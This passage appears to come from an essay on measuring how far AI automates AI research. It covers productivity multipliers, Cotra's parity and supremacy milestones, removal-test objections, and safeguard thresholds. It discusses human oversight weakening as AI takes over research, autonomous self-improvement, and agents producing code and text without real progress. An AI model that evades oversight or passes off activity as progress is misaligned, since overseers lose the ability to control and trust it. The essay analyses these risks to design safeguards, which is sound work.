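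Staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, which is reasonable because developers in its 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed. Even if the 12 is accurate, it could be consistent with the company-wide 1.9, because the 1.9 covers a whole year and this newest model didn't exist for most of it.

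A doubling is also weak evidence of how close a company is to Cotra's milestones. If AI makes a company 1.9 times as fast, it would keep about 53% of its progress without AI. Parity would then require AI alone to deliver more than 53%. But METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. So Anthropic may have reached its doubling while still far from parity, and perhaps short of adequacy. The 53% is rough, because today's staff without AI would differ from the staff of 2024, which was smaller and had less computing power but hadn't come to depend on AI.

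### Objections to the removal test

No company will dismiss its researchers to test whether AI can do the research alone. Cotra accepts that this makes adequacy hard to observe, because nobody would hand research to AI when it could barely do it. OpenAI's pauses in August, described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, didn't test this either, because they stopped training runs instead of leaving people or AI to continue alone.

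The result would also depend on when someone measured it. A company that suddenly lost its staff might continue for a month with experiments the staff had planned, then stall. If it lost its AI instead, its output might rise from 30 in the first month to 45 a year later, after it hired more people and relearned old methods. Lee thinks that if every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact, because the workers' unwritten knowledge would be lost. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on such knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could recover it by trial and error. Either way, a removal test should state how long it lasts and how much preparation the remaining side gets.

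The comparison depends just as much on how the team works. Suppose AI alone produces 105 units of output, and the team produces 100 because people approve every small step. By Cotra's definition, the AI has reached supremacy. But if the team would produce 120 with people choosing the projects and reviewing only the results, the AI came out ahead only because the team was badly run. A claim of supremacy is strong only if the AI outperforms the best team arrangement anyone has found.

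People may also stay for reasons that output doesn't capture. If a law requires a person's signature, for example, removing people would reduce lawful output to zero however good the AI is. Researchers could separate this effect from a real contribution by adding a group in which people sign the work but can't change it. Taste in choosing projects is harder to separate. Cotra's earlier test avoids the issue by measuring progress on relevant benchmarks, but it ignores whatever those benchmarks omit.

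Safety is the most important case. OpenAI wrote in September that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). People who stay to supervise may slow the work down, which would count against them in a removal test even though they are there to prevent harm. For the same reason, staff numbers can't show which milestone a company has reached.

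### Smaller experiments

A company could remove people from some projects instead of from the whole organisation. It could randomly assign similar projects to agents alone or to researchers with agents, give both groups the same computing, and compare the results. Kirgis and colleagues ran the agents-alone half of such a study. *Cyborg evals* proposes tracking the ratio A/T. The 25% test and supremacy require only A and T. Parity also requires H, which is getting harder to measure as people refuse to work without AI.

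Small experiments will tend to make people look less necessary than they are, because agents working without people on one project can still use software, data and ideas that people on other projects recently produced. That supply would stop if every project lost its people at once.

Another approach is to remove people gradually. Cotra suggests weaker milestones of this kind for a self-sustaining AI economy, such as how many people it would still need and whether they would need expert knowledge. She found it plausible that thousands would be enough, while Lee thought it would take far more. A research company could similarly halve the human hours on some projects and measure the loss. The result helps predict the effect of the next cut, but it shouldn't be extrapolated to zero people. For example, output might be 100 with 50 people, 98 with 25, 90 with five and zero with none. A straight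 line through the first two figures would predict a loss of only 4% from removing everyone.

A company could also let agents run a project unattended and record how long they keep making progress. This would directly test Cotra's guess about adequacy, since she expected them to get stuck within weeks. The company should choose beforehand how to measure progress and have outsiders judge it, because agents can produce a lot of code and text without making progress.

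### Acting before parity

METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating it fully. The main reason not to wait for parity is that a faster team can produce a dangerous model even if every researcher is still essential.

A larger speed-up also means that more progress happens while people wait for proof of it. At five times the pace of 2024, seven months of research would bring nearly three years of progress at the old rate. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection to OpenAI's Critical level and adds that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has reached that level. The paper proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. Independent measurement is a good idea, but two months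 is about 330 working hours, some 20 times the longest horizon that METR's tasks could measure reliably, so somebody would first have to build a test with much longer tasks. The time horizon also measures only what the AI can do alone, so it could miss a human-AI team that was already making dangerously fast progress.

Even a doubling takes time to detect. METR's estimate used about a year of data, so by the time the figure came out, the company had made roughly two years' progress at the old rate. Some of the safeguards Anthropic plans for this threshold, such as logging and analysing all critical development work and researching much stronger security, take more than a week to put in place.

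Oversight may weaken before parity too. OpenAI warned that people could struggle to monitor or direct research as AI does more of it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review had already become less common while people still ran every project.

Early thresholds may impose expensive safeguards on models that aren't yet dangerous. METR, for example, thought the July models might have crossed the warning threshold but agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Models should cross an early warning threshold while risk is still low, provided the response is proportionate. Anthropic's policy allows for adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which seems the right solution.

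Such a scheme could use both kinds of measurement. A team speed-up of 1.5, for example, could trigger outside review, full logging and tighter security, because a company can estimate the speed-up while people are still doing the work. Evidence that agents can sustain research unattended could trigger stricter rules on what they may run without approval. A company should have to show that its safeguards work before it lets agents continue without people, so it shouldn't wait until the handover to find out whether the agents can work alone.
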